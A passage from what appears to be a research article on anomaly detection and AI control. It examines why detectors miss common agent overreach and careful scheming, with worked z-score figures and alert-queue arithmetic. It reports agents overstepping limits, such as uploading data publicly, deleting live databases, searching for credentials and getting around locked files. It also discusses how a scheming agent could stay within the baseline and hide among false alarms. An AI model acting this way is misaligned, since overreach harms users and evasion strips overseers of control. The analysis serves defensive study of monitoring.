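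The two reviewers used the similarity scores as a guide, but the researchers did not test how many of the 16 an automatic threshold would have flagged. They did test a set of fixed security rules on planted attacks. The rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks the agent carried out and raised no false alarms in 32 other runs. All four misses involved a harmful setting inside the folder the agent had permission to edit, where much overreach also happens.

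None of these studies measured how often an anomaly detector catches a well-meaning agent that oversteps. Until recently, researchers had little data to test a detector on. Qu and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no existing benchmark measured overeager behaviour on harmless tasks. They have since recorded thousands of such runs, and researchers could now test a detector on data like theirs.

Some overreach would almost certainly stand out. Bühler and colleagues describe a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent that already had the right data uploaded it to a public website to get a link it could cite. A detector might well flag a first upload to an unfamiliar site. On 19 July 2026, unusual account activity set off an alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in.

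### Overreach that becomes normal

Anomaly detection is least likely to work on the overreach that happens most often. Suppose an agent takes a certain unauthorised action in a share *p* of its sessions, and the software records 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. The average is *p* and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a session that includes the action scores:

z = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

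If the action happens in 1% of sessions, the score is about 9.9 and the software raises an alert. At 10% the score is exactly 3, and at higher rates it never reaches the threshold.

Agents overreached in about a fifth of Qu and colleagues' runs, which would give an overreaching run a score of about 2. Those tests were meant to provoke overreach, and the figure combines 24 kinds of it, so a detector that tracked each kind separately might still flag many of them as unusual. It would be less likely to flag attempts to get around the locked files in Lim and Neo's audits, because agents made such attempts in about nine sessions out of ten. At that rate, an agent that tried would score 0.33 and one that did not would score −3, so software that flagged departures in either direction would report the agent that had behaved properly.

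Efforts to reduce false alarms can have a similar effect. One of Canale's better systems gives a signal less weight the more often its rule fires:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here *s* is the signal's original score and *f* is the number of times a day the rule fires. If overeager agents set off a rule against searching for credentials 90 times a day, each signal keeps a tenth of its original score. This spares the security team many repetitive alerts, but it also lowers the score by the same proportion when a scheming agent searches for credentials.

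A company could remove overreach from the records before building the baseline, but it would first have to work out which past actions users had authorised. A company that could do this reliably would have much less need for an anomaly detector.

### Scheming that stays within the baseline

Unlike a scheming agent, an overeager agent has no reason to make its behaviour look normal. A scheming agent may be able to keep its activity within the usual range, much like the CERT insider who emails files home over three months. In Shavit's tests of gradual change, the baselines caught only 13% to 15% of the events at a 5% false-alarm rate, even though nobody had designed those changes to evade the detector.

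A scheming agent would have to guess what the company considers normal, and it might be wrong. But if every copy of a model had been quietly misbehaving since the company installed it, the baseline would include the misbehaviour, and there would be no change to detect.

Anomaly detection may therefore catch rare, conspicuous overreach more easily than careful scheming, but it may catch common overreach less easily. Its average recall for overeager agents would depend heavily on the mix of rare and common acts.

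### A million actions

Even a fairly accurate control produces a long queue of alerts when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 1,000 are overeager and one is scheming. The control wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable actions and misses 17% of overeager ones and 5.7% of scheming ones. These error rates come from Anthropic's tests of its permission classifier, with the miss rate for data theft used as a proxy for scheming. An anomaly detector would probably do worse, and so might any control facing a careful schemer.

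| Kind of action | Number assumed | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 998,999 | 998,999 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000 |
| Overeager | 1,000 | 1,000 × 0.83 = 830 |
| Scheming | 1 | 1 × 0.943, so at most 1 |

The security team would get about 4,800 alerts. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 400 hours. If the team could read only 500 alerts, picked at random, it would have about a 10% chance of seeing the one caused by scheming.

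In this example, most of the queue is false alarms, so they hide the scheming action more than overreach does. Stopping all 1,000 overeager actions would shorten the queue by only 17%. But if the company improved the control until it wrongly flagged only 0.04% of acceptable actions, there would be about 400 false alarms, and the 830 flagged overeager actions would make up two-thirds of the queue.

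Those 830 alerts are also harder to dismiss than false alarms, because each one involves a real violation. An analyst who has traced hundreds of unauthorised credential searches to agents trying to finish their work will reasonably expect the next one to have the same explanation. In this example, the analyst would be right about roughly 830 of the 831 alerts and wrong about the one caused by the scheming agent.

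Ranking alerts by severity would not reliably separate scheming from well-meaning overreach, because overeager agents have deleted live databases and one step in a larger scheme might look trivial.

A company could also use a language model to sort the alerts. When Canale tried this, the model removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. A safer version sent the highest-risk alerts straight to people and let the model close others only when it was very confident. In three simulated companies, this system detected 61% of the attacks with about six false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it reviewed. In three new simulations, it dismissed four. Detection fell to 17% on types of attack that Canale had held back while tuning the system, which suggests that detectors may also do poorly on overreach they haven't been tuned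 to find.

Preventing overreach would make scheming easier to find. If clearer limits cut the overeager actions from 1,000 to 100, the more accurate control would raise about 480 alerts instead of 1,230, and the team could read them all in a week.
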